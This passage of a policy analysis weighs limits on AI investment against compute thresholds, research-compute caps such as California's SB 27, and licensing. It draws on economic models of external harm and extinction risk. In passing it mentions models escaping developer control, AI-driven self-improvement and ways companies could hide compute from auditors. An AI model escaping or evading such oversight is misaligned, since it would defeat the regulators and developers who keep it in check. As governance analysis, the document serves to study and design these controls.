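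Legislators could exempt medical work, but companies may hold back when they are unsure what a law covers. Gans (2024) cites a study which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability law. A vague exemption could discourage some of the research it was meant to protect. A high spending threshold would be clearer, since a small medical company would know that the law did not apply to it.

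Another worry is that a temporary limit might never end. Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, asked what proof would allow progress to resume, and warned that politicians could extend a delay indefinitely. The Sanders moratorium on data centres has no end date, which shows that the worry was justified. An expiry date, like the seven-year one in the COINS Act, would address it, but the limit would then lapse whether or not anyone had learned to build the next models safely.

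### Companies that already own compute

The Hoover Institution warns that excessive regulation could entrench today's giants "by freezing competition in place", and points to personal computers and internet start-ups as cases where newcomers broke up established power. A spending freeze would have almost exactly this effect. If the leader spends $40 billion a year and a challenger $5 billion, a freeze would preserve the leader's eightfold spending advantage.

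Under a common ceiling of, for example, $10 billion a year, a challenger could grow until its yearly budget matched the leader's, although the leader would keep an advantage from the chips it already owns unless the law counted their rental value toward the ceiling. The comparison with early computer and internet companies is also weaker than it looks, because their founders needed little money to start. A newcomer at the AI frontier needs billions of dollars with or without a limit, and a start-up well below the ceiling would be free to grow.

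A broad limit would still entrench existing companies to some extent. Companies under a spending ceiling would have less need to outspend each other, so they might keep prices high and profit from them. A government might accept that in exchange for a slower race, particularly if it taxed the profits, but customers would still pay the higher prices.

### Safety research and the timing of a slowdown

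Safety researchers share chips and a budget with the rest of the company, so a broad limit could reduce their work. They could still finish more of it before dangerous AI arrives if the limit delays that arrival enough. Suppose that dangerous AI is two years away and a limit doubles this to four. If the company cut its safety research by 30 per cent in response, it would still do 40 per cent more of it in the time available (4 × 0.7 = 2.8 years' worth at the old rate, compared with 2). It would do less only if it cut safety research by more than half.

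The calculation assumes that a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens, which is doubtful. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that slowing down helps most in "critical windows" close to a dangerous capability. Researchers can then experiment on models that nearly have the capability, and AI can do more of the safety work.

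Suppose that developers would normally need four years to build dangerous AI systems, and that the most useful experiments become possible only in the last six months. A limit that halved the pace of development starting today would stretch the four years to eight and the last six months to twelve, so society would wait four extra years to gain six extra months for those experiments. If the government instead cut the pace to a quarter during only the last six months, it would gain 18 extra months for them with a delay of 18 months.

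Timing is one of the strongest arguments against a blunt investment limit, because a spending freeze takes a year or more to have much effect. A government that waited for the critical window would act too late, but acting early would use up much of the delay on safer stages of AI development. Early action could still be right if nobody can recognise the window in time, and the post concedes that people may not know they are in it.

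### External harm and corrective taxes

In standard economics, a company might do too much dangerous research because of external harm, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The company will go ahead with a training run if its revenue *B* exceeds its cost *C*, but society gains only if *B* exceeds *C* + *H*, where *H* is the expected harm to everyone else. A corrective tax equal to *H*, an idea the economist Arthur Pigou developed in 1920, makes the company face the whole cost.

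Suppose a training run costs $2 billion, earns $3.5 billion and carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the company gains $1.5 billion while society as a whole loses $0.5 billion. A $2 billion tax would stop the run. Making the company pay after a catastrophe would work less well, because no developer has $10 trillion and bankruptcy would leave most of the damage unpaid.

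Unlike Pigou's tax, an investment tax depends on how much a company spends, which may have little to do with the harm. Suppose a second run also costs $2 billion, earns $3 billion by predicting the properties of new materials, and endangers nobody. A 100 per cent tax on training costs would stop both runs. Society would avoid a loss of $0.5 billion from the first and give up a gain of $1 billion from the second. On these numbers, the tax is worthwhile only if there are more than two dangerous runs for every harmless one.

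The argument applies equally to research, adoption and use, provided that someone can estimate *H*. Research also has external benefits because other people copy good ideas without paying for them, which is why governments normally subsidise it. The correct tax is the expected harm minus those benefits, so someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 5 million would want a subsidy instead.

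### Taxes compared with quantity limits

Once a government has decided to restrict something, it can set a price on it or cap the amount. With perfect information the two give the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which is better when the government doesn't know what restraint will cost companies. In his approximation, the advantage of a tax over a cap is:

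**σ² × (*s* − *h*) ÷ 2*s*²**

Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of restraint, *s* is how steeply the cost of each further cut rises, and *h* is how steeply the harm from each further unit of the activity rises. A tax is better than a cap when *s* is larger than *h*, and worse when *s* is smaller.

If the government sets a tax at the wrong level, companies do more or less research than it intended, whereas a cap set at the wrong level makes restraint cost more or less than intended. A cap is safer if a little too much research could cross a threshold into disaster, so someone who expects a sudden, AI-driven acceleration has good reason to prefer one. If the danger builds up gradually from years of accumulated knowledge and chips, one year's excess matters little, and a tax avoids the waste of an overly strict cap.

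Weitzman's basic result also assumes that uncertainty about the cost of restraint is unrelated to uncertainty about the harm. For AI, the two are probably linked. Jones (2023) observes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same circumstances in which it raises living standards most. If AI proved unexpectedly powerful, companies would willingly pay a tax and spend more just as the danger grew. This strengthens the case for a cap, which would still limit their spending.

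In Weitzman's analysis, caps are attractive because they provide certainty about the quantity the government controls. An investment cap limits dollars, but the harm depends on capabilities, which keep rising under a fixed cap as chips and methods improve. An investment cap therefore provides only part of that certainty.

### Waiting to learn about irreversible harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. In their model, each sector chooses between the two technologies. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. People become more confident that no disaster will happen as years pass without one.

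In the simplest case, where the two technologies are otherwise equally suited to a sector, the sector should adopt the new one only if:

**Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub> ÷ (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1) × Q<sub>N</sub> ÷ (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]**

The left side is the immediate gain, the output of the new technology minus that of the old. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is how soon it would come if it does, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket contains the resulting loss, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. The damage is δ times that output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and the *g*s are the two growth rates.

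In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the table applies their equations to two growth rates for the new technology.

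| Years without a disaster | Remaining belief in a disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

A more productive technology should spread more slowly, because its potential damage grows with its abilities and a short delay sacrifices little output compared with what is still to come. This argument holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

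Private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and a tax on use can correct this. In the same example, suppose a disaster would cost society three times a sector's output and the company twice that output. The right tax would start at 36 per cent of the sector's output if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent, and at 250 per cent if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Both are far above the 2 and 3 per cent rates in the bill now before Congress.

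One argument against broad limits is Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that a uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. If the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable for the companies concerned, they will still come first. Temporarily banning only the most dangerous uses can correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining the tax with the ban works better than either alone.

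This argument concerns the adoption of AI, so applying it to research takes care. In the paper's model, the technology keeps improving while society waits to use it, whereas an investment limit would slow the improvement itself. Another assumption is that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If they learn mainly by using AI, they learn less during a delay, and faster adoption may be better where it is reversible. The paper mentions experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work. An investment limit that stopped new AI models from appearing might give society more time without producing much of the knowledge that makes waiting worthwhile.

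### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones considers a starker choice, in which using AI makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his simpler model, each year of use raises consumption by *g* and carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should continue as long as:

***g* ≥ δ × *v***

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Judging by what Americans are willing to pay for safety, a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI brings 10 per cent growth, a 1 per cent yearly risk is acceptable because 6 times 1 is less than 10, but a 2 per cent risk is not because 6 times 2 is more than 10.

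How long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists represent with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If AI carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, society should then use it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. At the same yearly risk, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

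A second model treats extinction as a one-time risk that occurs when society starts using the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If risk aversion (γ) is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, but longer lives justify a great deal. Jones explains that medical progress and extinction are "in the same units", since both change people's chance of being alive. This is the best economic support for the medical objection to broad limits. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could halve death rates everywhere, each year of delay might mean 30 million more deaths.

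A critic on LessWrong, in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, complained that the conclusions more or less restate the assumptions, because people who care little about wonderful futures won't risk much to reach them. That is fair, though the model shows how much depends on a number that few participants in the debate state. Jones also counts a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it above 90 per cent in his example if AI does.

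The model compares using AI with never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety research has reduced the risk, but leaves this option out. His second model can be extended to include a delay. The next table shows how low the risk must fall for the delay to be worthwhile, assuming that γ is 2 and the risk of using AI today is 4 per cent.

| Length of delay | If AI only speeds up growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
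|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Five years | 3.4% | 1.0% |

A year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.6 if the medical benefits are counted. A delay that doesn't make AI safer is a net loss in either case, so the argument for an investment limit depends on how much safety progress researchers make while it lasts.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on the growth rate. In a later article, *AI与我们的经济未来*, Jones (2026) expects the tasks that people still do to limit economic growth for decades, and suggests that growth might eventually exceed 5 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, the highest acceptable yearly risk in the simpler model falls from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent. Jones has worked for Anthropic since June 30, 2026, but the company approached him only after he had finished the article.

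### Financial stability

Some people want to limit AI investment because it might cause a financial crisis, an argument separate from the one that the technology is dangerous. The Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing concerns the financial risk.

One danger is circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales and owns a stake in a fast-growing customer. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both the customer and the value of its stake at once, and lenders to either company may also lose money.

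A limit on AI borrowing early in a boom would reduce this danger, because banks and bondholders would never make the riskiest loans. A limit imposed later could trigger the losses it was meant to prevent, because share prices depend on expected growth. A share is worth roughly next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the growth they expect. If they demand 10 per cent and expect 7 per cent growth, the share is worth about 33 times the payout. If a new law reduces expected growth to 5 per cent, it is worth 20 times the payout, a fall of 40 per cent. The fall would come when investors learned of the law, perhaps long before it took effect.

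The effects of a limit would depend heavily on its form. A halt that covered half-finished data centres, as S. 4214 does, would leave lenders with buildings that earned no rent. A ban on all new AI loans would stop borrowers from replacing old loans as they fell due, and some would default. A limit that tightened over several years and allowed refinancing would be much safer. Chipmakers and builders would still lose, but owners of finished data centres might gain because less new construction would keep rents high.

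*Central Bankers Beware* (Connolly, 2026) asks whether Kevin Warsh, the new head of the Federal Reserve, will repeat the policies that turned the 1990s technology boom into a series of bubbles. Higher interest rates would restrain investment in the rest of the economy as well as in AI.

The wider economy might cope better than the lenders. In September Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, criticised the habit of subtracting data-centre construction from economic growth and concluding that growth would otherwise be far lower. If companies stopped building data centres, many of the workers and much of the electricity would eventually go to other uses. This is a good response to the fear of a permanently smaller economy, but it does much less to address the immediate losses to banks if their borrowers default.

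Financial stability is also a poor guide to which AI companies to restrict. A developer that pays for its research out of profits may pose little risk to banks even if its models are very dangerous.

### Positions in the 2026 debate

The best-known contributions of 2026 concern slowing or regulating AI in general and do not argue for an investment limit. In June, Martin Wolf, the economics commentator of the Financial Times, called for a global agreement on controlling AI in The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026), which also appeared in FT中文网. He argues that uncertainty about AI "justifies readiness, not complacency" and that people must remain accountable for decisions that machines make. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), published in September, goes further and describes slowing innovation as practically and politically hard, but the right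 decision.

Ezra Klein of the New York Times argued that pacing the frontier, the companies' preferred remedy, is not enough (Klein, 2026, *Há algo que precisamos fazer agora mesmo em relação à inteligência artificial*, a Portuguese edition of his column).

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) that AI leaders should look for solutions within their own industry instead of leaving regulation to politicians. This objection would apply to any state-run slowdown, including a spending ceiling or a licence. It is most persuasive if companies can coordinate by themselves, but even Amodei says that some agreements would need the government's help.

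The Portuguese economist Filipe Garcia came closest to discussing money. In *É inteligente abrandar a IA?* (2026), he warned that if the leaders slowed down, whether from ethical scruples or "asfixia financeira" (financial suffocation), they would only be giving time and resources to those who did not. This version of the China objection has the same weakness if the followers depend on the leaders' discoveries.

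Of those who support restraint, Carlsmith has the most reservations. He wants society to be able to slow AI development if safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes", and believes that even a limited or temporary slowdown could help considerably. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, which might concentrate too much power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He also thinks a clumsy slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, and he disagrees with campaigners who would largely give up technical safety research to work for a slowdown. The domestic rule he describes would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards. An investment limit would slow the company down without requiring it to show that its models were safe.

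## Comparison with compute thresholds, research-compute caps and licensing

The main alternatives to an investment limit regulate how a developer uses its chips or what its models can do. A compute threshold applies rules to training runs above a certain size. A research-compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go to making AI more capable. A licensing regime forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. Europe, California and New York already have laws with compute thresholds, and California's legislature has a bill for a research-compute cap, so both ideas have advanced further than a cap on AI investment.

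### Thresholds that trigger duties

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins. Training most language models takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that exceeds the legal threshold, the developer takes on extra duties, even if the model turns out to be mediocre.

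President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the first working threshold of this kind in October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but similar thresholds still exist elsewhere. Run costs in the table assume the same H100 speed and $2 hourly rent as earlier.

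| Rule | Threshold | Cost of such a run | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | Large developers publish a safety framework; serious incidents reach the state within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
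| California's AB 1, a bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | The duties in SB 53, plus embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement |
| MIRI's draft agreement, lower threshold | 10²² FLOP | $14,000 | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| MIRI's draft agreement, upper threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | A ban |

The European threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses the risks the law covers. A developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can apply the rules to a smaller model that does.

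None of the laws in force limits the size of a training run. xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the European threshold, and a developer can legally train a model that size if it completes the required testing and paperwork. The lack of a cap probably explains why the laws passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

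AB 1 would go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes it as SB 53 with real enforcement and notes that it would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Lawmakers introduced it on December 7, alongside SB 27 and SB 11. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium.

### Thresholds that ban training

MIRI's thresholds are much lower because they are meant to stop the development of more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for caution because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The upper threshold would prevent anyone from repeating some fairly ordinary training runs of 2025, such as those for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

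To enforce the ban, governments would first find the existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access to the data centres until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips.

The draft's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites fits these thresholds reasonably well. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in 18 days, so someone with a small cluster could complete a run that required approval without getting it. Reaching the upper threshold, above which runs are banned, would take about five years with 16 chips, or many more chips to do it sooner.

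### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

A limit in FLOP lasts somewhat longer than a limit in dollars. Cheaper chips let a company buy more operations for the same money but don't raise the number the law allows. Better algorithms weaken both limits. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the best model just under a fixed FLOP limit will have 27 times as much effective compute after three years, compared with 89 times under a fixed dollar cap. At a tenfold yearly gain, the figures are 1,000 and about 3,300.

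If training efficiency tripled each year, MIRI's proposed council would have to lower the upper threshold from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years to keep its ban at the same level of capability. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the threshold would have to fall to 10²² FLOP after two years, and an unmonitored cluster could then carry out a forbidden run in 18 days. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent this.

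Laws that impose duties above a compute threshold can also cover too many models. If chips keep improving at the current rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that costs $14 million today will cost about $4.2 million in three years, so many more companies will pass the European threshold, and it will cover more models that are far behind the frontier. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But better methods will make models dangerous at smaller scales, so even a fixed threshold will miss more dangerous models over time, and raising it would exempt still more.

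The main advantage of a compute threshold over a capability test is that regulators can use it to decide whether a company may start training a model. Regulators could switch to testing capabilities directly, which would be more accurate, but they could only run those tests once a model exists.

Another weakness is that the threshold applies to one model at a time, while most research compute goes to experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only the large training runs creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has used yet. If methods improve tenfold a year and a government blocks large runs for a year, the first run afterwards could bring the whole gain at once. Rivals could also steal the methods in the meantime. A cap on total research spending or research compute would slow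 the experiments too.

### A cap on research compute

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal combines their audited disclosures with a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research. In their example, most of the freed compute goes to customers, and the share for research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing its own research, by one year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Without pacing, capabilities work takes 66 per cent of compute in their example, so a 15 per cent cap cuts it by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its capabilities research will be back at the old level after about 13 months (ln 4.4 ÷ ln 4), and will stay about that far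 behind the path it would have followed. The delay depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in the company's compute | Lag from a 15 per cent cap |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 19 months |
| Fourfold | 13 months |
| Fivefold | 11 months |

This calculation assumes that every frontier developer complies, that progress depends only on research compute, and that the cap starts before AI has taken over most of the research. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Researchers would keep having ideas and might choose their experiments more carefully, which would shorten the delay. A company with unused discoveries could also keep releasing better models for a while.

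Even if the estimate is right, Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

Some companies may not mind such a cap much. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift more compute from research to serving users. Leicht thinks limits on research inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but warns that they seem fairly easy to game.

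The most obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden research on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland argues that almost every proposal for pacing has this weakness, including those that never mention compute. For example, a rule that delays the internal use of a new model fails if the company runs the model on hidden chips. The auditor therefore has to verify how many chips the company has and what it does with them. Dean and Larsen also worry about research that outside firms do for the company, and about staff who hide things from their own executives.

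### California's SB 27

Senator Becker's bill would turn this proposal into law, with some changes. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill has a $1 billion spending test, and Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, though he did not name them.

Each covered developer would publish a monthly report on its models' capabilities and its division of compute, along with employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. From April 1, 2027, developers would have to observe a deployment lag as well as the cap on research compute. The California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July, the office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome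 options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

The deployment lag is a waiting period after the last change to a frontier model's parameters, which Amodei also wants. During it, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make major improvements to its training methods. The bill leaves the length blank. Anthropic is trying 14 days, Amodei asked for 60 to 90 days, and in August the AI Futures Project suggested perhaps nine months.

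A cap has its full effect on the first day, while a lag has most of its effect when AI progress is very rapid. Suppose that today's models make research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that models from three months ago made it 1.4 times as fast. A three-month lag then slows research by only about 7 per cent. If the speedup from AI later doubles every three months, the same lag halves the speed of research.

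elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

The bill's exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP needs to be fixed. It lets a company leave research out of its accounts, and it could also defeat the lag, because a new small model may be better than the old large ones that the law allows for research. Lifland and colleagues think methods probably already improve fast enough for this, but the arithmetic is less clear. A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency comes to 5.6-fold over nine months, so a new model just under the limit would match an old one trained with 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a ninth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even at the highest estimate of catch-up progress, 60-fold a year, the new model would fall short of an old one trained with as much compute as Grok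 4. The exemption is a serious loophole, but a company that used it might still lose some research speed.

Another problem is that the bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose the method. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A company using half its chips for research at 16 bits and half to serve customers at 8 bits could therefore report a research share of 33 per cent instead of 50. Dean and Larsen's method would be harder to manipulate because it counts hours of chip use, weighted by chip quality.

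Enforcement would also be weak at first. Only the attorney general could bring a case, the penalties are civil, and the regulator could not audit companies itself. Lifland and his co-authors still think that, "quite optimistically", the bill might gain a year or so, but they worry that it would come too late. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers is May 2027, one month after the cap would start. Even an April start would be difficult, because California's laws normally take effect the following January unless two thirds of each chamber votes for an urgent measure. The session begins in earnest on January 4, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

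Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have done so a year ago, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke in favour. A prominent commentator known online as Roon supported other parts of the bill but was uneasy about capping a fraction of compute. Unease is reasonable, because a limit that rises with total compute gives a company an incentive to build more data centres.

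The power to require a minimum share for safety may matter as much as the cap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a regulator who can take compute from customers or from capabilities research and give it to safety research. Giving safety research some of the customers' compute early on reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 51 per cent, and from 25 to 14 per cent in a lower-risk scenario. The best tested rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

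This seems to count against a cap, especially one that sends most of the freed compute to customers. But the regulator in the model also sets a deadline for each new capability, which rules out a long delay. Gan also chose the initial chances of catastrophe rather than estimating them. The result is a good argument for protecting safety research when a government can gain only a little time, but it is much less informative about whether a government should try to gain more.

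### Licensing and the power to block a model

The strictest form of licensing would require a company to get permission before it trained a large model. MIRI's draft includes this for medium-sized runs. A national version might work as follows, though this is a reconstruction:

1. The developer applies, stating the planned compute, the training methods, its security and the abilities it expects the model to have.
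2. The agency tests the developer's previous model and small trial versions of the new one. If training goes ahead, it also tests partly trained versions along the way.
3. The agency approves the run, approves it with conditions, or refuses.
4. The developer can appeal to a court, but cannot train the model while it waits.

Amodei's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would act at a later stage. It models regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

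Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply these duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would publish its own risk assessments and, within six months of the law's enactment, hire at least one independent evaluator to review them. An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use if the company had not produced the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework suggests that the agency might have to sue to obtain these measures, and that companies could get a fast appeal.

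The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits automated research, the fourth danger in June.

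| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Licence to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed in advance | No | No | Yes, before training |
| Who tests | The company and an independent evaluator | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | The agency, or evaluators it appoints |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, a poor evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk above the damage or casualty limit | The developer has not shown that the run is safe enough |
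| What officials can stop | Mainly release | Release or use | Training |
| Role of the courts | May have to approve each penalty; fast appeals | Must find an imminent risk before officials can block a model | Hear appeals against a refusal |

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but critics disagreed. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The bill would also override some state laws, although under the framework Congress should do so only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic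 conceded this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The most important difference between these systems is how they treat a model when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. If evaluators thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the government would probably fail to prove an imminent risk under the leaked bill, and the company could release the model. A licence to train would require the company to resolve the doubt first. Licensing will therefore appeal more to people who fear a single irreversible mistake than to people who expect most warnings to be false, who will prefer the bill.

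Blocking releases also does little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model for research without releasing it. Anthropic's framework would require risk reports to cover much riskier internal models, but most of its penalties concern deployment. A rival federal blueprint from ARI, an advocacy group, would let the government ask a court to halt a system's development, internal use or release.

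### Expertise, delay and capture

A licensing agency needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. There are also too few outside experts to hire. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan from the same month, finding that most of what would make it work "has yet to be built". Under that plan, the evaluator could not block a release. An investment limit is easier to staff because thousands of accountants already know how to audit a research budget.

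Approval can also take a long time. Amodei gives seven to eight years as the typical time for a new drug to get through the American and European systems. AI reviews would have to be far shorter, but even then a backlog can build up. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and a team needs three months to test one. The agency needs five teams to keep up. If faster research doubles the number of applications and the agency doesn't grow, 20 models will be waiting after a year, and the next applicant will wait another year for testing to start. Someone who wants slower AI may welcome the delay, but its length would depend on the agency's hiring budget rather than on how dangerous the models are.

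Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a risk even with Amodei's chosen model, the FAA. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The leaked bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The June framework included better safeguards, such as a shared industry fund and the random assignment of highly rated evaluators.

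Large companies may also support strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Mowshowitz answers similar complaints about the California bills by arguing that their main restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories and so put them at a disadvantage. This argument is persuasive for SB 27, which has a $1 billion test. It would be less persuasive for a licence that every developer needed, because applying would cost a small company about as much as a large one.

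### The $10 billion company under each rule

The hypothetical company from earlier spends $4 billion a year on capabilities research, with $3 billion going to training and experiments and $1 billion to researchers. Suppose all of that $3 billion is spent on compute, along with the $4 billion for serving customers and half of the $1 billion for safety research. The company then spends $7.5 billion a year on compute, 40 per cent of it for capabilities research.

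| Rule | What the company must do | Capabilities spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of $4 billion on all research | Cut research by $1 billion | $3 billion to $4 billion |
| Threshold that triggers duties | Test its largest models, publish reports | $4 billion |
| Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Cancel any training run that would cost more than about $1.4 million | Little, if the research ban applies too |
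| Research-compute cap of 15 per cent | Move about $1.9 billion of compute to other uses | $2.1 billion |
| Licence to train | Wait for approval of its largest run | $4 billion, but with a delay |

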